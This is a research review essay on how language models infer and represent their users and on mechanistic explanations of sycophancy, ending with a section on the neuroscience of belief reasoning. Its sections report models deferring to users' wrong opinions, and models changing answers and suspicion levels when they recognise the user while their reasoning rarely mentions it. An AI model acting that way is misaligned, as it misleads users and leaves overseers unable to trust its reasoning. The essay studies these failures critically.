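Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, define a "revealed belief" as what a model's answers to questions on other topics imply about its user. For example, a model that answers "Where can I renew my driver's license?" with the name of an office in Tokyo has treated the user as living in Japan. They generate several answers and have another language model judge which value of a trait, such as country of residence, each answer assumes. Averaging these judgments gives a probability for each value.

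They used this method to build a training set covering 80 traits. In each example, a system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the user's message) gives the trait, and the user asks something for which it is relevant. One system prompt says that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. Choi and colleagues kept an example only if the model's answer revealed the right trait value a and satisfied

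P(a | question with system prompt) > P(a | question alone) + 0.01

The second condition excludes cases where the model would have assumed the trait anyway. For example, models often assume that a user lives in the United States.

#### Decoders that answer questions about activations

A linear probe can read only the trait it was trained for. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, proposed training a language model to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Choi and colleagues applied this to user models in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. They recorded a model's activations while it read the user's message and inserted them into a second copy of the model, called the decoder, in place of a row of question marks. The decoder then had to answer a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" They trained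 small matrices added to the decoder until its answers matched the revealed beliefs.

CoSToM used a similar arrangement, and its decoder could have inferred the speakers' desires itself from the words preserved in the activations. This is less likely with Choi and colleagues' training examples, because the decoder receives activations only from the user's message. For example, the message "How many calories should I be eating per day?" doesn't mention exercise, so if the decoder can tell how often the user exercises, the original model must have carried that information forward from the system prompt.

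The results on real conversations are less clear. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the decoder's answers matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the actual gender 56% of the time. The closer match to the revealed belief suggests that the decoder reads what the model has inferred. But the decoder began as a copy of the same model, so it would share that model's stereotypes and could make the same mistakes by guessing from the user's words.

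An experiment by Choi and colleagues helps separate these explanations because it changed the model's activations but not the words. While the model processed a message about eating kimchi stew every day, they increased the activations of 14 neurons linked to France. Both the model and the decoder became more likely to name France as the user's country. The decoder had not been trained on edits like these, and if it had been guessing from the words, it would have answered Korea.

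However, decoders that accurately identified traits from a model's activations couldn't always be used to control its behavior. Choi and colleagues found that decoders reading a single middle layer were about as accurate as those reading every layer. They then adjusted the activations until the decoder's output changed to a different trait. This usually changed the model's behavior too when the decoder read every layer, but had much less effect when it read only one. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar difference between the directions that best detect a property and those that best change behavior.

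#### A decoder whose evidence people can inspect

A decoder that answers in plain language is still a black box, so *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) limits its input to concepts that people can check. An encoder reads the activations at each word and passes on at most 16 of 32,768 learned concepts. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts can't be selected to suit a particular answer.

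They first trained the two parts together on web text, with the decoder predicting the next words from the concepts. They then trained the decoder on 78 of Choi and colleagues' traits and tested it on the other two, age and gender. When the first stage used enough web text, the decoder did about as well as one that received the full activations.

In one example, the system prompt said the user was a woman, and she asked about brain fog. The active concepts included one for words such as "her", "girl" and "she", although her message contained none of them. For a male user who asked about hormonal imbalances, the relevant concepts were for the names Jeff and Luis. The decoder could use these as signs that the user was male, but someone checking its evidence would have to guess why they were active.

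### How Belief Self-Distillation works

Choi and colleagues wrote artificial system prompts to give the model a known trait to infer. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, instead used existing conversations and let the model supply the labels. They studied 13 user traits across three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Five were demographic, such as income and education. The other eight included the user's intent, trust in AI, emotional state, and whether the user wanted the truth or confirmation.

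The method has three steps:

1. **Ask the model.** After each conversation, the researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about its user. They vary the wording and the order of the options, since models tend to favor certain letters, and average the probabilities. If four versions of the question about intent give "benign" probabilities of 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the label is 0.75 benign and 0.25 adversarial.
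2. **Compress the activations.** One copy of the model, the teacher, reads the conversation without the questions. A matrix A turns the vector h at its last token into a much shorter vector, v = Ah. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces 4,096 numbers to 128.
3. **Inject the result into a second copy.** The other copy, the student, sees only the multiple-choice question. A second matrix B expands v back to full length, and the researchers add it to the student's activations:

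student's new activation = student's activation + Bv

Training changes only A and B. It makes the student's answer probabilities q match the labels p by minimizing

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x) / q(x)]

where the sum covers the possible answers x. If the label is 0.75 benign and the student gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the difference is 0.75 ln(1.5) + 0.25 ln(0.5) = 0.13. It falls to zero when the student also answers 0.75 and 0.25. Since the student never sees the conversation, everything it learns about this particular user has to pass through the 128 numbers.

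The short vectors kept most of the information that probes could read from the full vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes matched the model's own top answer 77% of the time on the short vectors, 80% on the full vectors and 41% on random ones.

#### Changing what the model infers

Holmov and colleagues also steered the model with the short vectors. To change an inferred trait from male to female, for example, they subtracted the average vector for "male" from the average for "female" and injected the difference through B. The table shows how often this changed the model's answers about the trait, compared with doing the same in the full activations or adding a random vector of the same size.

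| Model | Short vector | Full activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The learned matrix B contributed to this advantage. When the researchers kept the short vectors but replaced B with a random matrix of the same kind, steering worked less well for 85 of the 86 trait changes they tried in Llama. The learned matrix had a smaller advantage over the random one in the other two models, where it did better for 62 and 71 of the 86 changes.

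Although the vectors are equal in size, the comparison with the full activations favors B, because training fitted only B to change the model's answers to these questions. The 78% is good evidence that the method controls those answers, but weaker evidence that it found where the model normally keeps its information about users. The researchers also give examples of steering changing open-ended text. Lowering the inferred income led to cheaper travel recommendations, and other edits changed a story's protagonist and a film recommendation.

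Steering one trait in Llama also changed the answers about the other 12 traits 37% of the time on average. Some spillover is reasonable, since learning that a person has a low income might change one's guess about their education. But spillover this large makes it hard to attribute a change in behavior to one trait.

### Stated traits and ordinary conversations

Earlier researchers often told a model about its user outright or used stereotypical cues. Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained on such prompts also work on ordinary conversations. They put sentences such as "I don't have much money" before unrelated requests and trained one set of probes on the resulting activations. They trained another set on the conversations from their main experiment, using the model's answers as labels. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

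| Probes trained on | Tested on stated traits | Tested on conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stated traits | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Conversations | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The scores are macro-F1, which combines how many cases of each trait value a probe identifies with how often its predictions of that value are correct. It weights every value equally, so a probe can't score well by always predicting the most common one. The probes trained on stated traits were nearly perfect on similar sentences but only slightly better than chance (about 0.34) on conversations. The other two models showed the same pattern.

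One explanation is that a model represents a user who says "I don't have much money" differently from one whose income it has to guess. Another is that the two sets of labels mean different things. In the first set, a user is labeled skeptical after saying "I don't really trust AI answers", while in the second the label comes from the model's answer when asked about the user, perhaps based on a hostile tone. Either way, near-perfect accuracy on stated traits is weak evidence of how well a probe will work on an ordinary chat.

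The result may not extend to all artificial data. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on whole role-played conversations and still got about 80% accuracy with real people, although on fewer traits and with only 19 participants. Also, more than half of Holmov and colleagues' own data came from a collection of adversarial prompts rather than ordinary chats.

### The default user

Holmov and colleagues averaged the short vectors over many conversations and applied their probes to the average, which gave a profile of each model's default user. In all three models this user was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned. The probes assigned a very high probability, 0.98, only to the good intentions.

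Individual vectors were close to the average, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction). Transformer activations tend to cluster around a common direction whatever they represent, so this similarity alone isn't evidence of a strong default. Holmov and colleagues point out that the average also depends on the conversations used to compute it.

Other ways of looking for a default user give different answers. Choi and colleagues found that when they asked Llama-3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. In the 8-billion-parameter version, they found that only requests for a Wikipedia infobox or an obituary weren't heavily biased on gender. They found no such exceptions in the 70-billion-parameter version. A model may therefore make different assumptions about the user for different requests rather than have a single default.

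#### Agreement between models

The three models also represented differences between users in similar ways. Holmov and colleagues compared the models' short vectors for the same conversations after subtracting each model's average. The similarity averaged 0.75, where 1 means the vectors have the same arrangement. It fell to 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the conversations so that the paired vectors no longer came from the same one.

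The shuffled comparison rules out coincidence, but not similarities that have little to do with users. Two models that arranged conversations by topic would also score well above the shuffled figure, because they had read the same text. A better control would compare other parts of the models' activations for the same conversations, to test whether information about users matches more closely than information in general.

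The researchers also tried moving vectors from one model to another. They used the average vector for each trait value to rotate and rescale the first model's vectors to fit the second's. They then tested conversations for which the two models had inferred different traits. The second model's probes gave the first model's answer in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% after a random rotation. This suggests that the models encode traits in partly compatible ways, but the test relied on probes and didn't show that the second model would behave differently if given the first model's vectors.

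### Do the vectors represent the user?

The labels in Belief Self-Distillation are the model's answers to questions about its user, so the vectors might represent only what the model would say if asked. Holmov and colleagues argue that a user model should be defined by the beliefs that shape the model's behavior, not by traits that someone else assigned to the user, which they consider compatible with Dennett's view of belief. But Dennett looks for patterns across many kinds of behavior, and answering multiple-choice questions is only one kind. Choi and colleagues' revealed beliefs are closer to Dennett's approach, because they depend on what the model does when it isn't asked about the trait.

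Some of the labels also seem unstable. On average, 72% to 78% of the answers to differently worded and ordered versions of a question matched the majority answer. With two possible answers and four versions of the question, a model that answered at random would match its own majority 69% of the time. Answers about intent were much more consistent, at 92% to 95%.

Researchers could compare the two kinds of label directly by using Belief Self-Distillation to change the inferred income, then asking the model to suggest a restaurant, a birthday present and a place to stay. If all three suggestions change in the expected direction and unrelated answers stay the same, the model uses what the vector represents outside the multiple-choice test too. The published examples suggest that this might work, but they are few and were selected, so they can't show how reliably.

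#### Intent or the appearance of the request

Holmov and colleagues also find that whether a model refuses a request depends partly on the intent it infers from the user. However, what they call intent could simply reflect how harmful the request looks, with no separate information about the user.

Two features of the study make this hard to rule out. In a single adversarial prompt, the request is often the main evidence about the user's intent, so the two vary together in much of the data. The direction from adversarial to benign was also nearly the same as the directions from skeptical to trusting, from hostile to conversational, and from low to high tolerance of AI errors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. A person can be skeptical of AI without having bad intentions, so a model that represented these traits separately should give them more distinct directions. The shared direction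 might instead represent how friendly or hostile the text is.

Researchers could separate the user's intent from how harmful the question looks by having different people ask the same question. Suppose two users ask which garden plants are poisonous to dogs. One has just described a new puppy, and the other has spent the conversation complaining about a neighbor's barking dog. The readings should differ if the direction represents intent, and be about equal if it represents how harmful the question looks. The users' earlier messages would need to match in tone, since otherwise a difference could reflect hostility.

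### When the model recognizes the person asking

Chat models often defer to the opinions their users state. They can also change their answers when they recognize who is asking. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that companies offer to the public, whereas the experiments on activations used open models that are mostly much smaller.

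The main experiments used Claude Code, a programming assistant that can place the user's email address in the model's context. The experiments tested Claude with 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields, and 70 ordinary members of the US population. For each identity, the context contained the person's name, email address, and job or affiliation.

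None of the tasks was about the user. Claude predicted how it would act in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that might be harmful. The researchers compared each identity's average results with those for the ordinary people.

For well-known people in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. The effects were in the same direction but smaller for invented people with the same employers, so both the affiliation and the particular person seem to matter.

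These averages are small, but some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, as the user, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5.0 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation among the ordinary identities. Claude was also suspicious of her borderline requests 7.3 percentage points less often, while it was suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender's 14 points more often. On average, Claude refused requests outright about as often for well-known people in AI as for ordinary users.

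Selecting the most extreme of 280 identities tends to exaggerate the effect. Zhong and colleagues partly addressed this by testing Askell's name on 24 models from six families, including mostly models that had not been used to select her. Confidence was lower for her than for ordinary users in 22 models, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. But different models show the largest effects for different people. In a full test of GLM-5.2, Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest overall shift, and Askell ranked 45th.

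#### What the model says about who is asking

In the main experiments with Claude, a judge model found that the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials. Across the 24 models, newer versions generally did this less often, although the changes in behavior remained. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user in 30% of its reasoning traces on these tests, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

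This makes a model's written reasoning a risky way to check whether its user affected an answer. The model isn't necessarily hiding the influence, because a name can affect the output without any step that the model could report.

These results also don't show what the models infer about the people they recognize. Claude might infer that a safety researcher wants cautious answers, or that the conversation is probably a test. Alternatively, Askell's name appears in many texts about AI systems and their limits, and that association alone could make cautious wording more likely. Zhong and colleagues measured behavior, not activations. Probes for the model's representation of what the user wants or knows could help decide between these explanations, if they worked on the same prompts and if changing that representation removed the effect of the name.

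### Predicting the user's next message

A model that has inferred what its user wants should also be able to roughly predict how the user will react to an answer. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (*Beyond the Assistant Turn*, 2026) tested this by having 11 open-weight models answer a question and then write the user's next message. A message counted as a genuine follow-up if it responded to something specific in the conversation, but not if it repeated the original question, started a new task or continued as the assistant.

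When the models always chose the most likely next word, the user messages they wrote after their own answers were rarely genuine follow-ups. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 96.8% of a set of school math problems, but fewer than 1% of its user messages were genuine follow-ups. Random sampling produced more, raising the rate for Qwen3.5-27B on the same problems from 0% to 22%.

These low rates may reflect the questions more than the models' information about their users. Someone who has just received a correct answer to a math problem may have nothing more to say about it, so moving on to another problem would be realistic, even though it counts as a failure here. When Shekkizhar and colleagues cut off the end of the assistant's answer, giving the user a reason to respond, GLM-4.7's follow-up rate on the math problems rose from 1% to 55%. Qwen3.5-27B stayed at 0%, so users having nothing to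 say can't be the only cause. Writing as the user is also an unusual task for a chat model, and failing at it doesn't show that the model lacks information about the user when it writes its own replies.

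## Does a model keep what its user believes apart from what is true?

If a user tells a chatbot, "I believe that people use only 10% of their brains," and then asks, "Do I believe that people use only 10% of their brains?", the right answer is yes, because the question is about the user's belief, even though the claim is a myth. A chatbot that answers "No, that's a myth" corrects the claim but doesn't attribute the belief to the user. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the data scientist James Zou says that if he asks ChatGPT what fraction of the brain he believes people use, it asks for more context and explains the myth instead of giving his figure.

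Identifying what a user believes looks easier than following the story about Sally's marble, because the user states the belief outright. A program could answer correctly by repeating the user's words.

### The KaBLE benchmark

Suzgun, Gur, Zou and colleagues (2024) study such questions in *Belief in the Machine* with a benchmark called KaBLE ("Knowledge and Belief Evaluation"). They argue that researchers had concentrated on theory of mind and overlooked the more basic differences between fact, belief and knowledge. KaBLE has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In the first-person task, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?", and the model chooses between "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The right answer is always "yes", even though half of the 1,000 statements are false. Other tasks ask what a third person believes, or whether a statement is true.

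*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final study, with 24 models, in November 2025. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives these averages. "Newer" means GPT-4o (May 2024) and later models.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
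| Drop when the user's own belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop when a third person's belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models almost always acknowledged that Mary believes something false, so their problem was with first-person beliefs rather than false beliefs in general. This may be because people ordinarily ask what someone else believes but rarely need to ask what they themselves believe, so "Do I believe that X?" may sound like a request to check X.

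This also raises a doubt about the scoring. A reply that corrects the user may be more helpful than a bare "yes", but KaBLE counts it as wrong. "Undeterminable" is also defensible on a strict reading, since people can claim to believe things they don't. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* (2025), Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School, accepts that correcting false information is fine, but objects that the models check the fact before they have registered the belief. A free-text reply could acknowledge the belief and then correct it, but in a multiple-choice test the model has to pick one letter.

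### Answering a different question

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person task with ten newer open-weight models. They also tried telling the models not to check facts and to answer only about the user's stated belief. The table shows how often each model answered "yes".

| Model | True claim | False claim | False claim, with instruction |
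|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85% | 28% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

The largest Llama and Gemma models hardly have the problem, but three of the four Qwen models fail on about two thirds of the false claims. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models such as GPT or Claude.

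In this failure, called "task confusion", the model answers whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it. The models' written reasoning often shows this. Given a false claim about the First Crusade, Gemma 3 12B wrote that the question was whether the statement is true, noted that the pope was Urban II, not Urban III, and answered "no". A judge model classified 42.9% of a sample of reasoning traces as fact-checking. On false claims, those traces led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the others.

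The accuracy gap between true and false claims also varied with the user's wording. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones when the user said "I believe", 49 points lower with "I am certain" and 50 points lower with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. A model that fact-checks would produce this reversal, because doubting a false claim is correct.

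Across four phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", instructing the models to fact-check lowered their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 37.2%, while instructing them not to fact-check raised it to 80.7%. Both instructions mention "the user's stated belief", so that phrase alone can't explain the improvement. But since the right answer is always "yes", an instruction that merely made models more agreeable would also raise the score. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the options, which rules out a preference for a particular letter but not for the word "yes". They suggest adding questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would help test for this.

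In nine of the ten models, attention to the claim was higher when the model answered wrongly about a false belief. Nguyen and Salim reduced this attention while the model wrote its answer by adding a negative number α to the claim's attention scores. With α = −2, the claim's weight falls to about 14% (e⁻²) of its original value before rescaling. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy about false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy in judging whether the same kind of claim is true fell only from 83% to 80%. A general bias towards "yes" would have lowered the second score much more. The other nine models improved by about one point at most, so this mechanism doesn't explain the failure in general.

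### Sycophancy and what might cause it

Sycophancy is the opposite of the failure in KaBLE, where the facts interfere with the model's answer about what the user believes. In sycophancy, the user's opinion affects the model's answer about the facts. The word usually means agreeing with a user against the evidence, but *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines it more precisely as a change of answer caused by the user stating a belief. By this definition, a model that would have given the same wrong answer anyway is not sycophantic, so experimenters need matched prompts with and without the opinion.

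There are three main explanations, and they predict different things inside the model.

The user's opinion might replace the right answer in the model's internal representations. If so, a probe for truth should no longer favor the right answer after the user states that opinion.

The model might **defer**, giving the user's answer while still representing the right one. If so, the probe should still favor the right answer, and researchers should be able to change how often the model defers without changing which answer it represents as right.

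Or the model might treat the opinion as **evidence**, as people often do. Bayes' rule then says how far the opinion should move it:

P(answer | user says B) ∝ P(user says B | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6, B 0.2, and C and D 0.1 each. A user who names the right option 70% of the time, and each wrong one 10% of the time, says B. Multiplying each option's probability by the chance that the user would say B if that option were right gives 0.06, 0.14, 0.01 and 0.01. Rescaled to sum to 1, these put B at 0.64, so switching is reasonable. If the model had started at 0.95 for A and 0.03 for B, A would still have a probability of about 0.8. The opinion of a user who guesses at random should not change the probabilities. If models give in because they treat the user's opinion as evidence, a truth probe's output should move in proportion to how reliable the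 user seems, and models should give in mostly when they were unsure.

### Where in the model the opinion takes effect

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models with around 7 billion parameters each on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Before each question, the user stated a wrong opinion, with wording like "I believe the right answer is B". The models gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions where a model would have given the same wrong answer without the opinion, so they overstate sycophancy as *THESIS-MoE* defines it.

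In other versions, the user claimed to be a beginner, to have some experience, or to be an expert. The claimed level of expertise changed each model's agreement by at most 4.4%. Grammatical person mattered more. On average, models agreed 13.6% more often when the user was the expert ("I believe") than when the prompt described an expert in the third person ("they believe").

These results fit the evidence explanation poorly. An expert's opinion should count for more than a beginner's, and a professor's opinion is equally good evidence whether the professor or someone else reports it. A tendency to repeat whichever letter the prompt just mentioned could explain why expertise didn't matter, but it wouldn't explain the difference between "I" and "they".

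To find the layers involved, Wang and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the activations at each layer, a method called the logit lens. It gives a score *l* for each of the four options, as if the model had to answer at that layer. They rescaled the scores:

DS(x) = (lₓ − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The highest-scoring option gets 1 and the lowest-scoring gets 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten layers. The runs with and without the user's opinion separated at layers 16 to 19. The right answer pulled ahead when the opinion was absent, but when it was present, the user's answer pulled ahead and the right answer never gained a strong lead.

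Wang and colleagues conclude that the user's opinion overrides what the model has learned. But the logit lens shows which answer letter the model favours at each layer, and a model can favour an answer while other parts of its activations still represent it as false. The layer results therefore fit both displacement of the learned knowledge and deference to the user.

They also swapped activations between the two runs. Putting activations from the plain run into the opinion run reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But for Llama they made the swap at layer 32, the last layer. The model has nearly finished computing its answer by then, so the swap shows little about how the opinion led to that answer. Swaps at layers 16 to 19 would be more informative.

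Their explanation of why expertise had no effect is also doubtful. At layer 32, the average activations for the three levels of expertise were very similar (cosines of 0.90 to 0.997), while the average for opinions with no claim of expertise pointed the opposite way (−0.96 to −0.998). They infer that the models don't encode expertise. But if they centered the four averages around zero, as is standard for the plots they used, three similar averages would force the fourth to point the other way. Layer 32 is also the last layer, which is a poor place to look for facts about the user because it mainly serves to choose the next word. Chen and colleagues used probes to predict a user's education very accurately from inside a chat model, so a model could encode expertise without using it here.

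### Does the model still register the error?

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the most direct case for deference, using twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output differed between prompts in which the user held a wrong opinion and prompts in which the user held a right one. A second ranking compared plain false statements with plain true ones, on different facts. If a model detects a user's error the same way it detects any false statement, the same heads should rank highest in both.

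The two rankings largely shared the same top heads. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%.

Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. Its sycophancy rate rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on factual statements barely changed, going from 69% to 70%. Evidently the heads had been helping the model resist the user but weren't needed for judging facts. Deference predicts this result, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The factual test involved no user opinion, so it can't show that the model still represented the truth while the user was pressing it. The result for Qwen3-8B is even weaker evidence, because its accuracy was 50% before and after, which is what guessing between true and false would give.

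Training that made models less sycophantic seems to have changed what they did about a user's error more than whether they detected it. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share the same base weights but had different later training. The sycophancy rate was 39% in the first and 3.5% in the second, but the overlap between the two sets of heads was similar, at 57 of 72 and 51 of 72. Pandey also trained two smaller models to be less sycophantic. The rate fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, but a probe trained on users' errors separated true from false statements about as well as before.

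The title claims more than this, though. Pandey's comparisons, as described, average over all the prompts, including those on which the model didn't agree with the user. Gemma-2-2B's sycophancy rate was 28%, so most of its "this is wrong" signal could come from those prompts. Measuring the signal only where the model agreed with the user would test the claim directly.

*Not One Belief* (2026) comes closer to such a test, and its result points the other way. It fits a truthfulness probe to a model's first answer, freezes the probe, and applies it again after the user replies. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. If the probe detects what the model represents as true, the user's reply changed that too, as the displacement and evidence explanations predict. The probe could instead detect whichever answer the model currently favors, in which case its reading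 would move under any of the three explanations.

Truth probes give some reason to suspect that a user's challenge could change a probe's reading without changing what the model would say about the fact in another conversation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds the probes reliable mainly for recalled facts, and reports that the truth direction depends on the layer and on whether the prompt tells the model to assess correctness. A user's challenge could affect the reading in the same way as that instruction.

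*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) measured how strongly three models' activations favored the right answer under a neutral prompt, and used this to predict whether the models would later agree with the user. The predictions were barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.58 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1). If models give in because they are unsure, the relationship should have been stronger, unless the measure itself was poor.

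Models that reason in writing before they answer may also differ in where signs of sycophancy appear. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) trained probes to detect sycophancy from activations at the ends of sentences in the reasoning. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probes did 15.2 percentage points better than classifiers given only the text, so the activations carried signs of sycophancy that the words didn't. In Falcon-H1R, the text classifiers did 8.7 points better than the probes.

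### Truth, agreement and the speaker's belief

If a model represents what its user believes separately from what is true, researchers should be able to find a different direction for each in its activations. The closest they have come so far is separating truth from agreement.

Pandey compared agreement and disagreement on contested questions with no factual answer. The resulting direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness (absolute cosines below 0.14), although many of the same attention heads contributed to both. Agreeing with someone therefore involves more than representing their claim as true. But this direction reflects whether the model agrees, and a model can represent a user's belief without agreeing with it.

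Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared how models give in to users on facts and on opinions. In their conversations, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, the assistant corrects it or stays neutral, and the user pushes back. They trained probes to detect whether the model then gave in. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on the factual conversations also detected giving in on opinions, with an AUROC of 0.91. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was only 0.61. The vectors for steering the two behaviors were similar in Gemma (a cosine of 0.84) and unrelated in Llama (−0.11).

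Opinions have no right answer for the user to displace, so the shared direction in Gemma looks more like a general tendency to go along with people, which favors deference. However, the probes read activations at the end of the model's reply, after it had already written that the user was right, so they may partly detect those words. The steering results are better evidence because each vector also changed how often Gemma gave in on the other kind of claim.

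None of these experiments isolates a direction for what the user believes. In Pandey's comparison of right and wrong opinions, the user believes every claim in the prompts, true or false, so belief never varies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates the model's own answer from the user's by first asking the model the question with no user opinion in the prompt, then writing prompts in which the user prefers the same answer or a different one. But its labels mark whether the model's reply is honest, rather than what the user believes.

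Finding the missing direction for the user's belief would require an experiment like the one Zhu and colleagues used for Noor's pitcher, with users who assert or deny true and false statements. Changing that direction should then reverse the answer to "Do I believe that X?" without changing the answer to "Is it true that X?" KaBLE already contains both questions. Such a direction may not exist, since Steele and colleagues found that models stored Anna's color and the real one along the same directions and used a separate signal to select between them.

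### Which explanation fits which models

The evidence for deference is strongest for recalled facts in several open-weight models, especially Gemma-2-2B, where silencing a few attention heads made the model far more sycophantic but no worse at judging facts. The change from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B suggests that the same holds for much larger models, but this evidence is less direct because Pandey could no longer show at that size that the model needs the shared heads.

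It is unclear whether Qwen2.5-7B keeps what its user believes apart from what is true. Wang and colleagues found the same late shift in Qwen as in Llama, and the probe's output in *Not One Belief* changed along with Qwen's answer, so Qwen's representation of the truth may change when the user states a belief. Truth probes are too unreliable to distinguish displacement from deference on problems that a model has to work out rather than recall.

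The evidence explanation fits worst in the models that Wang and colleagues tested, but those are small, and several are old. A more capable model might well give an expert's opinion more weight than a beginner's. The prompts in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) could test this, because they attribute a false claim to the Encyclopedia Britannica in one version and to an anonymous Reddit post in another. A model that treats opinions as evidence should shift further toward the claim when it is attributed to the encyclopedia, and further still on questions it was unsure about.

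## How do brains encode other people's beliefs and preferences?

People also have to keep what they know separate from what someone else believes. Neuroscientists have three main ways of studying how the brain does this. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity by several seconds. It covers the whole brain and can be used with healthy volunteers, but each measurement comes from a block of tissue a few millimeters wide. According to the McGovern Institute's *Neuroscientists identify individual neurons responsible for complex social reasoning in humans* (2021), imaging captures the activity of many thousands of neurons at once.

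Electrodes inside the brain can record single neurons to the nearest millisecond. Researchers normally use them only in people who need brain surgery anyway, so the recordings come from few people and from wherever the surgery allows. Like fMRI, these recordings show only what activity accompanies a thought. To find out whether the thought depends on a region, researchers study people with damage there, or briefly disrupt the region in healthy people with magnetic pulses sent through the skull.

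### The mentalizing network

In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher proposed that the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), a region above and behind the ear, may compute what other people believe. They linked the TPJ to "reasoning about the content of mental states", as quoted in *The neural representation of mental beliefs held by two agents* (Özdem, Brass and colleagues, 2019).

The usual test of this idea compares brain activity during false-belief and false-photograph stories. *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions* found the largest difference in the precuneus, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back (t = 10.7). The right TPJ (t = 6.4), the medial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead (t = 6.3) and the left TPJ (t = 5.4) also responded more to the false-belief stories. *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*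 reports the same main regions, which researchers call the mentalizing network.

Many imaging studies have only about 20 participants, so *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing* (Arioli, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2023) pooled published results. Thirty-four experiments, with 769 participants, compared reasoning about beliefs with reasoning about physical facts or records. Another 17, with 323 participants, compared false beliefs with true ones. This comparison is useful because a false-belief story creates a conflict between what the participant knows and what the character thinks. A photograph story also creates a conflict, but Arioli and colleagues see no evidence that it controls for conflict between two people.

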